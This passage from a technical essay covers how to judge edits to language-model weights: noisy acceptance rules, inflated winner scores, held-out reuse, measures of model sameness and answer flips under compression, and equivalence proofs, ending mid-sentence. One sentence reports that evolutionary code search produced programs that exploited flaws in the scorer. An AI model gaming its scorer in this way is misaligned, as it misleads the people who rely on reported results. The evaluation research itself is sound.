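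Suppose that an edit has no effect on ability, and that the program samples both models' answers independently. Let *D* be the edited model's correct answers on one batch minus the current model's. Since neither model is better, *D* is as likely to be +3 as −3, and the same goes for any other value. If *t* is the chance of a tie, then

P(D ≥ 0) = (1 + t) / 2

The edit needs *D* ≥ 0 on both batches, but two ties don't count, because the edit would not have gained an answer. So

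P(pass) = ((1 + t) / 2)² − t²

The number of correct answers follows a binomial distribution with 32 questions and a 12% chance of success on each. Two independent draws from this distribution are equal with probability *t* = 0.155, the sum of its squared probabilities. The chance of passing is then 0.333 − 0.024 = 0.309, so a useless edit passes about three times in ten.

The 12% figure makes little difference. The formula gives a chance of 1/4 with no ties, rises to 1/3 when a third of batches tie, and falls below 1/4 only when more than two thirds do. Bigger batches make ties rarer, so under the same one-answer rule they would move the chance towards 1/4, not zero.

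The search tries four edits in its first round. If all four are useless and the tests are independent, at least one passes with probability 1 − 0.691⁴, or 77%. If the program scores the current model once and compares all four edits with that score, the probability falls to about 62%, because one lucky score for the current model can keep all four from passing.

The stricter rule uses two batches of 128 questions and asks for three more correct answers in total. The same calculation, extended to edits that do harm, gives these chances of passing:

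| True accuracy after the edit | Two batches of 32, gain of 1 | Two batches of 128, gain of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 12% (no effect) | 31% | 26% |
| 10% | 20% | 9% |
| 6% | 5% | under 1% |

The stricter rule is much better at stopping harmful edits, but it does little to stop useless ones. A useless edit changes the model without benefiting the user, and it may alter something that the maths questions don't measure.

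### A model that edits itself

Ling and colleagues had Qwen3.5-0.8B propose edits to its own weights. For each proposal, the model receives the latest practice results and a catalogue of 318 tensors (the arrays that hold its weights). It picks one or two tensors, reads some statistics and up to 64 of their values, and proposes an operation on a block of entries, such as multiplying them by a number. If the edit passes, the edited model answers the next questions and proposes the next edit.

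The loop ran with two interfaces. The shuffled interface lists the tensors in random order, applies the looser rule, and allows 4, 6 and 12 valid edits in three successive rounds. The ordered interface lists the tensors by layer, applies the stricter rule, and allows 8 valid edits in each of four rounds. Some of the best models from the shuffled interface then went through further editing under the ordered one. The benchmarks were GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems, and MATH500, a set of 500 harder problems.

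| Benchmark | Original model | Best shuffled | Best ordered | Best continued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | about 12% | 31.9% | 61.0% | 62.2% |
| MATH500 | about 7% | 22.0% | 24.7% | 32.2% |

These gains are real. They were measured on full test sets that the search did not use, and 22 of the 24 models that Ling and colleagues selected for testing were significantly better than the original. The edit behind most of the 61.0% result raised the number of correct answers from 12 to 78 on one practice batch and from 20 to 87 on the other, increases too large to be plausibly explained by luck.

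The program kept only 12% of the valid edits, fewer than it would have kept if none of them had any effect, so many must have been harmful. Under the shuffled interface, more than 40% of the rounds that kept an edit lowered accuracy on the validation questions, which the editor never saw. Under the ordered interface, a third of such rounds on maths also lowered it.

Validation scores are noisy too, and would fall nearly half the time after edits that had no effect. These percentages therefore don't show that 40% of kept edits did harm. They would fit a mixture of a few excellent edits and many that did roughly nothing. In the longest runs on maths (12 runs of eight rounds each), the kept edits left validation accuracy unchanged on average, which supports the same explanation.

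Selection also affects which runs are reported, since the models in the table come from the three runs with the largest validation gains out of 12 or 24. Ling and colleagues therefore chose some runs in advance, by a fixed rule, and tested them regardless of how they turned out. Under the ordered interface, these pre-chosen runs gained an average of 24.7 points on GSM8K and 7.7 on MATH500, while the three selected runs gained 42 to 49 points on GSM8K and 15 to 18 on MATH500. A test score of 61.0% is a fair estimate for that particular model, but someone who ran the search once should expect about half the gain of the selected runs. On MATH500, one of the three pre-chosen runs that continued from an already improved model fell from 28.4% to 23.4%.

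### What random edits achieve

A random-edit baseline shows how much of a result the search loop can produce when edits are chosen at random. Ling and colleagues first applied 352 random edits to the original model, one at a time, and scored each on 128 questions. They also had the unedited model answer the same questions about 45 times with different random seeds, and took the middle 90% of the resulting score changes as the noise band, so a score change inside the band does not distinguish an edit from no edit.

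On GSM8K, 78 of the 352 edits scored below the band and 24 scored above it. By construction, about 5% of useless edits land above the band, so about 18 would have done so even if all 352 were useless. An engineer who accepted all 24 could therefore have kept mostly edits that scored well by chance. Some were real improvements, though. Ling and colleagues rescored the best eight edits per benchmark on 512 further questions, then ran each winner on the full test. The winners scored 22.3% on GSM8K and 14.0% on MATH500, both about double the original score.

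Ling and colleagues ran the random sampler through the whole loop with the same acceptance rule and number of valid edits as the shuffled interface. Its best GSM8K model scored 32.8%, slightly above the 31.9% from self-editing. On MATH500 it found no improvement under these conditions and reached only 13.6% with about 70% more edits, whereas self-editing reached 17.3% in the comparable set of runs. They haven't run random search under the ordered interface, which produced the largest gains, so it is unknown how much of the 61.0% could be achieved by chance.

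### Why the winner's score is too high

Each measured score is the candidate's true accuracy plus an error. Picking the highest score favours candidates with a large positive error, and the winner's error tends to grow with the number of candidates. If 100 equally good candidates have independent, normally distributed errors, the best score averages 2.5 standard errors above the true accuracy. On 128 questions at 12% accuracy, one standard error is 2.9 percentage points, so the best of 100 edits that have no effect on accuracy would score about 19%, then about 12% on new questions. The inflation is usually smaller when candidates differ in quality, because the winner is then selected partly for its quality.

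The best mathematics edit in *Exploring Weight-Space Programming* improved accuracy, but its first score was inflated. The editor, GPT-6 Astra, tried five strengths of a change to one column of a matrix in Qwen3.5-0.8B, all on the same 48 questions. The best strength raised the number of correct answers from 7 to 28, a gain of 43.75 percentage points. The gain was 31.1 points on 1,152 fresh development questions and 29.45 points on the held-out test. The edit still more than quadrupled test accuracy, but the gain on the test was about a third smaller than on the first 48 questions.

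The paper tabulates 14 such searches, one for each combination of seven benchmarks and two models, with 0.8 billion and 9 billion parameters. In all 14, the best gain on development questions was larger than the gain on held-out questions. The average fell from 20.4 points to 6.7. Five of the searches show the range:

| Model and benchmark | Best development gain | Held-out gain | Astra's decision |
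|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8B, instruction following | +43.75 | +36.72 | keep |
| 0.8B, medical questions | +17.19 | +0.24 | discard |
| 9B, mathematics | +29.69 | −0.35 | discard |
| 9B, graduate-level science | +6.25 | +1.01 | discard |
| 9B, scientific problems | +12.50 | +3.03 | keep |

Selection can't be the whole explanation for the 9B mathematics result, which looks like the worst case of inflation. The gain was 19 extra correct answers in every 64, which is too large to be ordinary luck. The two sets of questions were also very different. The unedited model scored 54.69% on the development questions and 97.70% on the held-out ones, where it had only 2.3 points left to gain. The development pool included problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, and Astra chose which questions to use and how long the answers could be. The edit might have helped with hard problems, or with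 answers that had to be short, without helping on the held-out questions, so the development score could be accurate and still be a poor estimate of held-out performance.

Astra discarded that edit and submitted the original weights, as it did in 6 of the 14 searches. Its instructions were to keep an edit only if the gain on questions not used to choose it was clearly larger than the standard error. In the medical search, one candidate gained 17.19 points on 64 answers and then 6.25 on 128 new ones. Another candidate fell from 1,376 to 1,356 correct answers out of 3,072. None of the eight edits that Astra kept lowered the held-out score, while three of the six it discarded did. This evidence is encouraging but thin, because one of the kept edits had no effect on the test, and the model with another solved two of 65 programming problems where the original solved one.

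### Reusing the same questions

Statisticians have a standard bound for scoring many models on one set of questions. If someone fixes *k* models in advance and scores them on *n* questions drawn at random, then

P(some score is wrong by more than ε) ≤ 2k · exp(−2ε²n)

Testing 100 models takes about 1,660 questions if all the scores are to be within five points of the truth with 95% confidence. Testing 10,000 models, a hundred times as many, takes about 2,580 questions, or only about 55% more, because the number of questions (*n*) grows with the logarithm of the number of models (*k*).

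That bound fails when earlier scores influence later models, because the later models then depend on the quirks of the test questions. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, show how large the error can get with an attack on the leaderboard of a machine learning competition. The attacker submits random guesses for yes-or-no questions and notes which submissions score better than half. For each question, the attacker then submits the majority answer among those lucky submissions. Each one agrees with the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and the vote adds these small advantages together. The final submission scores well above chance on the leaderboard but no better than chance on other questions. The error grows in proportion to √(k/n), compared with √(log k / n) for models fixed in advance. An editing loop has a similar effect, though unintentionally, when it keeps edits that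 score well by luck on one fixed calibration set.

One defence limits what the searcher can learn from the held-out questions. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) presents an algorithm called Thresholdout, which compares a model's scores on a training set and a held-out set. If the scores are close, the algorithm returns the training score, which reveals almost nothing about the held-out questions. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the held-out score with random noise added. After it has returned a fixed number of these noisy scores, it stops returning scores of either kind.

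Blum and Hardt's own method, the Ladder, reports a new score only when it beats the previous best by more than a step η. Otherwise it repeats the previous best. Their theorem covers any sequence of models, however the searcher chooses them. After *t* models, the probability that the reported best loss differs by more than ε + η from the true loss of the best model so far is at most

exp( −2ε²n + (1/η + 2) · log(4t/η) + 1 )

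The proof uses the fact that a loss between 0 and 1 can fall by η only about 1/η times. The searcher therefore receives little new information, and the search could have taken few enough paths for the standard bound to cover every model on every path. The guarantee applies only to the record. According to Blum and Hardt, no efficient method can accurately score more than about *n*² adaptively chosen models, under a common assumption in cryptography and computing theory. The Ladder avoids this limit by not scoring every model.

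An acceptance rule that requires a minimum gain resembles the Ladder, but editing loops only partly meet the assumptions of the Ladder's theorem. The theorem requires scores between 0 and 1, so it covers accuracy but not perplexity, which has no upper limit. The questions must also be drawn at random from the population that matters, and those in the 9B mathematics search plainly were not. Finally, the searcher must see only the Ladder's output. The editor in Self-WSP sees reference answers, parts of the model's responses and the results of rejected edits, so the guarantee doesn't apply to the practice questions.

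Ling and colleagues reduce the problem in other ways. They draw new practice batches every round, so reuse is mostly confined to the edits within one round. They never return validation scores to the editor, so the simpler bound holds for the validation questions. Their 24 runs of four rounds give 96 models scored on 512 questions, and all 96 scores should be within nine points of their true values with 95% confidence. The GSM8K gains are far larger than nine points, but some of the MATH500 gains are not, so the final test matters more for MATH500.

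The Ladder's guarantee is also weak at realistic test-set sizes. Even with the best choice of step, the formula requires about 34,000 questions to guarantee, with 95% confidence, an error of at most ten percentage points after 100 models. More questions are needed when several searches share one test set. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of questions needed to control the error grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds, and parallel searches would act like separate accounts.

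These bounds cover the worst case, and ordinary searchers are not trying to extract the hidden answers. When Blum and Hardt applied the Ladder to 1,785 real submissions from a competition on photo quality, it produced nearly the same ranking as the ordinary leaderboard, and there had been little overfitting to correct. They suggest that people who use a test set only to check for clear improvements already behave like the Ladder. The theory therefore helps an engineer more with deciding what to hide from the search than with calculating an error bar.

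### Which remedy removes which error

Requiring a larger minimum gain would directly reduce the number of useless edits that pass. Under Self-WSP's stricter rule, the difference in correct answers between two equally good models has a standard deviation of about 7, so the required gain of 3 is less than half a standard deviation. If edits were judged by the total alone, the rule would have to require at least 13 more correct answers out of 256 to keep a useless edit's chance of passing below 5%. It would have to require 19 to keep below 5% the chance that any useless edit passes in a round of eight. The GSM8K edit that gained 133 correct answers would have passed easily. But an edit that raised the model's true accuracy by two percentage points would pass the 13-answer rule only about one time in six, so a strict rule makes progress by small steps very slow.

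The risk of accepting an edit that isn't an improvement also grows with the number of tests a search runs. *SGM* (2025) describes a search that sets a total error budget in advance and divides it among all its updates. The search accepts a change only with a statistical certificate whose error probability fits within that update's share. This limits the probability of ever accepting a change that doesn't improve the stated objective, but later edits may need more evidence than earlier ones.

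Larger batches shrink both errors, but slowly, because halving the noise takes four times as many questions. They also don't stop useless edits from passing unless the minimum gain rises too, as the table of passing chances shows. A fresh batch is no more precise than an old one of the same size, but scoring the winner on it removes the inflation, because the luck that helped the edit win doesn't carry over. This is why Ling and colleagues scored the best eight random edits again before choosing one.

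Paired comparison scores both models on the same questions, which removes the noise from one batch being harder than another. For example, two models might each answer 80% of 1,000 questions correctly, with each right on ten questions that the other gets wrong. If each model had its own 1,000 questions, the difference between their scores would have a standard error of 1.8 points. On the same questions it is 0.45 points, and matching that with separate sets would take 16 times as many questions. The advantage is smaller for sampled answers. Kundu and *Exploring Weight-Space Programming* both use the same random seeds for the original and the edited model, but two long answers diverge once a single token differs.

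Even with paired comparisons, a weak acceptance rule can let useless edits through. Blum and Hardt's practical version of the Ladder accepts any gain larger than one standard error of the paired difference. A single useless edit would pass this test about 16% of the time, and at least one of four would pass about half the time if the tests were independent. Blum and Hardt call their use of the test heuristic because it doesn't correct for repeated testing.

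A final test on held-out questions gives an unbiased score for the finished model if the experimenter uses it only once and doesn't then go back to pick a different model. The test can expose earlier bad decisions but can't undo them. In one of Kundu's experiments, Claude was writing a network to play the Atari game Breakout and discovered a mistake on its last permitted trial. It saved a correction it couldn't test, and Kundu had decided in advance that the last saved weights would count. The corrected network never served the ball and scored 0 in all 100 evaluation games, while the best version Claude had tested would have scored 31.7.

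None of these remedies shows why a gain occurred. Random-edit controls help with that because they can keep the size of an edit while destroying its pattern. *Writing Weights or Training Them?* (2026) shuffled the entries of one of Astra's published edits within each matrix and concluded that the gain depended on how the changes were arranged, not just on their size. *Exploring Weight-Space Programming* compared its best mathematics edit with a random direction of equal size. The original model answered 6 of 48 questions correctly, compared with 20 after the chosen edit and 10 after the random one. This is evidence that the chosen direction mattered, but it comes from a single random draw on a small batch.

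Another kind of control removes part of the method. Kundu found that rescaling the last normalisation step of Qwen3.5-0.8B accounted for about a third of the mathematics gain from Claude's edits. This rescaling acts like a change in how randomly the model samples its words. *What Does Weight-Space Programming Add to Diffusion Editing?* (2026) warns that gains credited to a language model's edit can come from other components of the system, which would work just as well with an ordinary editing algorithm.

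A random baseline also needs an equal budget, or the comparison favours the more elaborate method. In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) compared evolutionary search, in which a language model revises earlier programs, with having the model write each program from scratch. A revision used about six times as many tokens because its prompt included earlier work. With equal token budgets, and with programs that exploited flaws in the scorer removed, evolutionary search was ahead by 5% or less in 12 of 15 comparisons. In the other three, all on one geometry problem, it was ahead by 23% to 28%.

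## What it means for two models to behave the same

The second premise of the argument for trusting an edited model is that models with equal scores behave the same case by case. Whether this is true depends on the score and on what "the same" means. Researchers use at least five standards for sameness.

### Five standards of sameness

Call the original model *f*, the edited model *g*, and the set of inputs that matter *I*. For each input *x*, a model outputs a list of numbers, one for each possible answer. The strictest standard is identical outputs:

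f(x) = g(x) for every x in I

Removing two weights that always cancel each other meets this standard, but most edits that shrink a trained network change its outputs at least slightly. Teuber, Kleine Büning and colleagues (2021), in *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks*, use two looser standards to ask whether a compressed network is equivalent to the original. Under ε-equivalence, the outputs must differ by less than a fixed amount ε:

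‖f(x) − g(x)‖ < ε for every x in I

The double bars stand for the size of the difference, for example the largest change in any one number. Under top-1 equivalence, only the highest-scoring answer has to match:

argmax f(x) = argmax g(x) for every x in I

Teuber and colleagues recommend ε-equivalence for networks that predict quantities and top-1 equivalence for networks that sort inputs into categories.

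Closeness on average tolerates exceptions. It can mean a small average KL divergence between the two models' probabilities, or a small average total variation, which is the amount of probability that moves from some answers to others:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(a) − Q(a)|

Here *a* runs over the possible answers. If the probabilities of two answers change from 70% and 30% to 60% and 40%, the total variation is 0.1. The weakest standard is equal accuracy, which only requires the two models to get the same number of answers right.

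Identical outputs meet all the other standards. The rest don't form a neat ladder, because several of the implications one might expect fail:

| Two models can have | without having | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| outputs within ε | identical outputs | 70% and 30% become 69% and 31% |
| outputs within ε | the same top answer | 50.1% and 49.9% become 49.9% and 50.1% |
| the same top answers | outputs within ε, or closeness on average | 99% and 1% become 51% and 49% on every input |
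| closeness on average | outputs within ε, or the same top answers | 99% and 1% become 1% and 99% on one input in a million |
| closeness on average | equal accuracy | 50.1% and 49.9% become 49.9% and 50.1% on every question, so accuracy falls from 100% to 0% |
| equal accuracy | any of the others | each model gets half of a set of yes-or-no questions right, and they disagree on every question |

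Agreement on one measure sometimes guarantees agreement on another. If two models give the same top answer to every question, they have the same accuracy on those questions. If no probability changes by more than ε and there are *k* possible answers, total variation is at most *k*ε/2, which is a useful limit for four options but too loose for 50,000 tokens. A small KL divergence also guarantees a small total variation, because Pinsker's inequality limits total variation to √(KL/2). A small total variation does not guarantee a small KL divergence, which is infinite if the edited model gives zero probability to a token that has any probability under the original.

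An edit can preserve a model's top choices without preserving its probabilities, and the difference can matter in practice. Khan and Tiwari (2026), in *Sirius-Tiamat*, compressed Laya, a model with 421 million parameters that reads a text and a question and gives a probability to each of several named options. Deleting the top 8 of its 28 layers moved 61% of the probability, on average, but changed the top option on only 2.4% of 1,494 test items. A program that uses only the top option would behave almost as before, but one that passes uncertain cases to a person would behave differently, because the model's average confidence had already fallen from 92% to 35% when seven layers were gone. Rescaling the outputs with a single constant repaired most of the damage to the probabilities without changing the top option on any item.

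A claim that two models behave the same is incomplete without the set of inputs *I*, which matters as much as the standard. When Khan and Tiwari instead rounded Laya's weights to 4 bits, the top option changed on 4.3% of items like those in its training data and on 21.4% of questions from public benchmarks, which were unlike that data.

### Equal accuracy with different answers

An original model and an edited model can both answer 700 of 1,000 questions correctly even though the edit turned 50 right answers wrong and 50 wrong answers right.

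| | Edited model right | Edited model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model right | 650 | 50 | 700 |
| Original model wrong | 50 | 250 | 300 |
| Total | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |

A model can score 70% on 1,000 questions both before and after an edit, even though 10% of its answers flip between right and wrong. If *a* answers turn wrong and *b* turn right, the number of correct answers changes by *b* − *a*, while the number of flips is *a* + *b*. Equal accuracy only shows that *a* and *b* are equal. With 300 wrong answers before the edit and 300 after, the number of flips could be anywhere from 0 to 600.

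*Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) introduced flips as a measure of how compression changes language models. Dutta and colleagues acknowledge an earlier measure, "label loyalty", which Xu and colleagues defined in 2021 for compressed versions of BERT, an older language model. They applied six quantization schemes to models from the Llama 2 and Yi families and tested them on seven sets of questions. Accuracy usually changed by less than one percentage point. One conservative 8-bit scheme caused few flips, but the others caused many, on up to 13.6% of questions. A 4-bit version of the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 lost only 0.15 points on the MMLU exam, but 6.4% of its answers flipped.

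A real case matches the invented one almost exactly. A model from the company Cohere scored 69.522% on the GSM8K maths problems both before and after 8-bit quantization, but 12.4% of its answers flipped between right and wrong. Since the score didn't change, equal numbers must have flipped each way. Dutta and colleagues also tried removing a model's last layers, removing individual weights, and cutting rows and columns from its matrices. As they removed more layers or weights, flips rose steadily even while accuracy barely changed.

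Counting flips still misses some changed answers, because a model can replace one wrong answer with another. Dutta and colleagues leave these cases out, partly because users may care less about them. Including them would raise the count by 19% on one set of questions and by 43% on MMLU.

Equal perplexity is no better as evidence that two models behave the same. A model that gives the next two tokens of a text probabilities of 0.5 and 0.1 has the same perplexity, about 4.5, as an edited version that gives them 0.1 and 0.5. Dutta and colleagues added random noise to a model's log-probabilities. Perplexity stayed at 5.70, while KL divergence rose from 0 to 5.67 and the share of tokens the model predicted correctly fell from 61.3% to 21.5%. They offer this as an analogy for compression, but it probably overstates the problem, because an edit changes the scores before the model converts them into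 probabilities that sum to one. Independent noise at that stage would raise perplexity on average.

### Why near-ties flip first

A model's top answer can't change unless some score moves by at least half the gap between the two highest scores. If those scores are *s*₁ and *s*₂, the gap, or margin, is *d* = *s*₁ − *s*₂. When every score moves by less than *d*/2, the top answer's score stays above *s*₁ − *d*/2 and all the others stay below *s*₂ + *d*/2. These limits are equal, so the top answer stays the same. For example, shifts of 0.05 can't change the top answer if the margin is 0.2. They may change it if the margin is 0.02, but not necessarily, since both scores can move in the same direction.

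Margins also explain why the two kinds of flip nearly cancel. Models tend to be less sure when they are wrong, so their wrong answers change more often, which nearly makes up for the fact that only some of those changes produce a right answer. Dutta and colleagues found that the largest Llama 2 model's top answer on MMLU led by an average of 0.76 in probability when it was right and 0.43 when it was wrong. One 4-bit scheme changed 5.0% of the model's right answers and 13.2% of its wrong ones. Per 100 questions, about 3.2 right answers became wrong and 4.9 wrong answers changed, about half of them to the right option. Accuracy therefore fell by only 0.8 points.

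Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026), in *The Vulnerability Window*, turned the margin account into a formula for reward models. A reward model scores candidate responses to a prompt, and engineers use it to choose between them. If compression adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to the margin *m* between two responses, then

P(flip) = Φ(−|m|/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A decision with a margin of σ would flip 16% of the time, and one with a margin of 2σ would flip 2% of the time. In all 30 combinations of model and 4-bit scheme that they tested, at least 89% of the flips had margins below 2σ. Under one scheme, the share of decisions with such narrow margins fell from 24.9% in a model with 0.6 billion parameters to 7.0% in one with 8 billion, which helps explain why the smaller model flipped more.

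The formula predicts where flips occur more reliably than how many occur. It predicted too many in all 30 cases, but too few for one language model that judged pairs of responses by choosing "A" or "B" (23.6%, when the true figure was 37.6%). The basic pattern does not depend on a normal distribution. *When Does Low-Bit Quantization Preserve the Decisions of Vector Search?* (2026) proves that, for any distribution, the chance of a flip is at most the chance of a small margin plus the chance of a large error in the wrong direction.

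### How divergence becomes changed answers

A search can score candidates by their KL divergence from the original, as Sieberling and colleagues do, but a divergence of 0.01 doesn't show how many answers have changed. In *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, Felicio (2026) measured how divergence relates to changed predictions in 802 compressed or otherwise perturbed copies of 19 language models. Felicio ran each copy and its original on the same text and counted the positions where their most probable next tokens differed. This count is broader than flips because it doesn't require a right answer.

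The share of changed tokens was close to the average total variation. The ratio between them had a median of 1.05, and it lay between 0.89 and 1.29 for 95% of the copies. For KL divergence, Felicio fitted a square root:

share of tokens changed ≈ κ √KL

The number of changed tokens grows roughly as the square root of KL divergence. When an edit shifts the scores by a small amount *e*, margins shift in proportion to *e*, but KL divergence grows as *e*². Halving the number of changed tokens therefore requires reducing the divergence to about a quarter of its value. In one family of models, an extra round of training to prepare a model for quantization reduced KL divergence to 29–57% of its usual value, but reduced the number of changed tokens only to 55–77%.

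The factor κ ranged from 0.130 to 0.565 across combinations of model and text, so a KL divergence of 0.01 could mean that 1.3% of the tokens changed or 5.7%. Most of this variation comes from how the divergence is spread over the text. Suppose every token of one text has a divergence of 0.01, while in another text one token in a hundred has a divergence of 1 and the rest have none. Both texts average 0.01, but the number of changed tokens tracks the average of the square roots, which is 0.1 for the first text and 0.01 for the second. In maths solutions most tokens are nearly certain and the divergence is concentrated in a few, so the same KL divergence means fewer changes there than in encyclopedia text. Total variation avoids the problem because it grows in proportion to *e* at every token, so its average needs no square root.

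This matters little within one search, because every candidate runs on the same text. When two copies of one model ran on the same text and their shares of changed tokens differed by at least 10%, KL divergence ranked them in the wrong order in 0.2% of cases. Across different models and texts, it did so in 10.8% of cases, and total variation did so in 1.3%.

Felicio then tested the relations on Python code, with predictions registered in advance for eight of the same models. The square-root law held in all eight, and the ratio of changed tokens to total variation stayed between 0.98 and 1.05. Three more detailed predictions about KL divergence each failed in at least half the models. In a second test on three new models, the ratio mostly held but fell to about 0.91 on code for one. Total variation transfers to new text much better than KL divergence, though not perfectly.

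Felicio's explanation for a ratio near 1 may not apply to every kind of edit, because it assumes that an edit moves the scores roughly like random noise, and deleting layers can shrink all the scores together. On familiar kinds of items, the ratio in Khan and Tiwari's model was 0.92 for rounding weights but only 0.07 for deleting layers. Felicio found a much smaller departure from 1 for deleting layers, so the effect seems to depend on the model.

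There is also a guarantee that covers any edit. If the top token changes, the total variation at that position must be at least half of the original model's lead δ in probability. To see this, let *i* be the old top token and *j* the new one, so that *Q*(*j*) ≥ *Q*(*i*). Then

δ ≤ P(i) − P(j) ≤ [P(i) − Q(i)] + [Q(j) − P(j)] ≤ 2 TV

since neither the probability that *i* loses nor the probability that *j* gains can exceed the total amount moved. It follows that the share of changed tokens is at most *F*(*h*) + 2TV/*h* for any *h* above zero, where *F*(*h*) is the share of positions with a lead below *h* and TV is now the average. If 5% of positions have a lead below 0.2 and the average total variation is 0.01, at most 15% of tokens can change. The usual ratio would predict about 1%, so the guarantee is safe but loose.

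### Whether a flip is damage

Many flips do no harm. In one of Shewale and colleagues' reward models, 4-bit quantization changed 119 of 2,985 decisions. Of these, 60 became wrong and 59 became right, so accuracy fell only from 88.41% to 88.38%. If the original model was almost guessing on these pairs, the new guesses are about as good as the old ones. When they had reward models pick the best of 64 solutions to a maths problem, compression changed the chosen solution on 14.6% to 65.7% of problems, depending on the model and scheme, but it changed the final answer on only 2.6% to 9.6%. Dutta and colleagues call flips only a warning, and accept that accuracy may be enough if the model's real task closely resembles the test.

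But gains for one user don't make up for another's losses. In the 1,000-question example, someone who had checked the original model's 700 right answers and built a procedure around them would find 50 of them wrong, and the accuracy score would not reveal it. Some software, including stored responses and tests that compare a new version with an old one, relies on exact agreement with the original model, so even a correction can break it. The fact that a changed answer was a near-tie is also little reassurance to a user who never sees the margin. Khan and Tiwari point out that decisions are unstable where the model is unsure, which is where a user is least able to notice a change. Their partial remedy is to send the least confident answers to a person, so a system that already does this will expose users to fewer flips.

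Flips can also go mostly in one direction when the inputs are designed to fool the model. Shewale and colleagues gave reward models correct maths solutions alongside persuasive wrong ones. Under one 4-bit scheme, 146 decisions became wrong and 54 became right. Under another scheme, on a different family of models, more decisions became right than became wrong.

The number of changed outputs doesn't show how much harm the changes do. Felicio compared two ways of pruning the same small model that produced the same KL divergence and nearly the same share of changed tokens on maths problems. One lost 33.3 points of accuracy and the other gained 4.8. Boggust, Sivaraman and colleagues (2024), in *Compress and Compare*, report a similar range in practice. Some changes after compression are imperceptible, but one team's object detector began to produce jittery outputs, which nobody noticed until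 a demonstration on the device. A low flip count is good evidence that little changed on the tested inputs. When the count is high, the only way to tell whether the changes are damage is to examine the changed answers.

### Edits that should change something

When a developer edits a model to correct a fault, zero flips would mean that the edit had failed. Sameness then has to be relative to a specification, which states where the model should change and where it should not. Let *T* be the set of target inputs and *R*(*x*) the acceptable outputs for a target input *x*. The edit meets the specification if

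g(x) is in R(x) for every x in T

D(f(x), g(x)) ≤ ε for every x in I that is not in T

where *D* is whatever measure of difference suits the use. For top-1 equivalence, *D* is 0 when the top answers match and 1 when they don't, and ε is 0. With no target inputs, this reduces to the ordinary standard for compression. If *T* is the 300 questions that the original model got wrong in the earlier example, the 50 corrections are progress and the 50 new errors violate the specification, although equal accuracy treats the two groups as cancelling out.

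A developer has to choose a specification before judging whether an edit preserved the intended behaviour. Khan and Tiwari deleted eight layers from Laya, then retrained the shortened model on the correct labels. Retraining raised accuracy on familiar kinds of items from 87.6% to 89.6%, but it also raised the share of decisions that differed from the original model's from 2.5% to 7.0%. Whether the retraining helped therefore depends on whether the developer wanted correct answers or a faithful copy of the original.

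The definition is hardest to apply near the edge of *T*. Suppose a town has a new mayor, and a developer edits a language model to give the new name. Paraphrases of "Who is the mayor?" clearly belong in *T*, and "Who was mayor in 2019?" doesn't. But the edit should probably also change the answer to "Where was the mayor born?", and perhaps to "What does the former mayor do now?" If *T* contains only the original question and its paraphrases, a model can satisfy the specification only by keeping its old answers to these other questions, even if it then contradicts itself. If *T* contains everything that follows from the new fact, nobody can list it completely. Although the formulas are exact, the developer still has to decide which consequences of the change to include in *T*.

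For inputs that vary continuously, such as sensor readings, some specifications are impossible to meet. Suppose the original network outputs 0.2 for all readings near 0.5. The developer wants the edited network to output at least 0.9 for readings of 0.5 and above, and to differ from the original by at most 0.1 for readings below 0.5. Just below 0.5, the edited output can be at most 0.3, and because standard networks are continuous functions, it can't jump from there to 0.9. The developer has to leave a gap between the two regions, where the specification doesn't limit what the edit does.

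The task becomes possible, except for a tie at exactly 0.5, if the model only has to give the right top answer on each side of 0.5. But the top answer's lead must then shrink towards zero as readings approach 0.5 from either side. The edit therefore creates new near-ties, which are the answers a later edit is most likely to flip.

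## Proving and testing that two models behave the same

A network with one input and two units is enough to show how testing can mislead:

f(x) = ReLU(x) + 0.1 ReLU(x − 2)

ReLU, the rectified linear unit, outputs its input when that is positive and 0 otherwise. Suppose a search program prunes the second unit of the original network *f*, leaving *g*(*x*) = ReLU(*x*). The pruned unit output 0 for every input from 0 to 2, so no test in that range will show a difference between *f* and *g*. At *x* = 3, *f* outputs 3.1 and *g* outputs 3.0. If a device switches on whenever the output exceeds 3.05, its decision flips for inputs between about 2.955 and 3.

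Those inputs make up 1.5% of the range from 0 to 3. If a tester draws 100 inputs uniformly at random from that range, the test will miss all the flips about one time in five. A proof covers every input in a range.

### Region by region

As long as no ReLU unit switches on or off, a network is a linear function of its input. The units in the example switch at 0 and 2, which gives three regions:

| Inputs | f(x) | g(x) | f(x) − g(x) |
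|---|---|---|---|
| below 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 to 2 | x | x | 0 |
| 2 to 3 | 1.1x − 0.2 | x | 0.1x − 0.2 |

A linear function on an interval is largest at one of the ends, so the outputs differ by at most 0.1 for all inputs up to 3, with the largest difference at *x* = 3. The proof does not cover larger inputs, and at *x* = 100 the difference is 9.8.

Geometric path enumeration, which Teuber and colleagues extended to pairs of networks in 2021, does the same for networks with many inputs. The program starts with a set of inputs, such as all sensor readings close to a typical one, and pushes the set through the original network. When it reaches a ReLU unit that is on for part of the set and off for the rest, it cuts the set in two and continues with each piece. It then pushes the inputs in each finished piece through the edited network, cutting again where necessary. Both networks are linear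 on every final piece, so the program can find the largest difference between their outputs there with linear programming, a standard optimisation method. The two networks don't need to have the same structure.

The difficulty is the number of pieces, since a network with 300 units has 2³⁰⁰ (about 10⁹⁰) conceivable on-off patterns. Far fewer occur within a small set of inputs, but there can still be too many to handle. Teuber and colleagues tested nine pairs of networks, some for reading digits in 8 × 8 pixel images and some based on ACAS Xu, a family of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 5 inputs and 300 ReLU units each. Cutting at every unit took 54,390 seconds in total. They reduced this to 1,553 seconds by approximating the effect of some units and cutting only when the approximation was too loose to settle the question.

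### Both networks as one set of constraints

A second approach gives the problem to a general-purpose solver. Li and Li (2025), in *MUC-G4*, describe the usual encoding for a single network. Every unit has one variable for its input, *z*, and one for its output, *h*. The weights become linear equations that connect the layers, and each ReLU becomes a choice between two cases:

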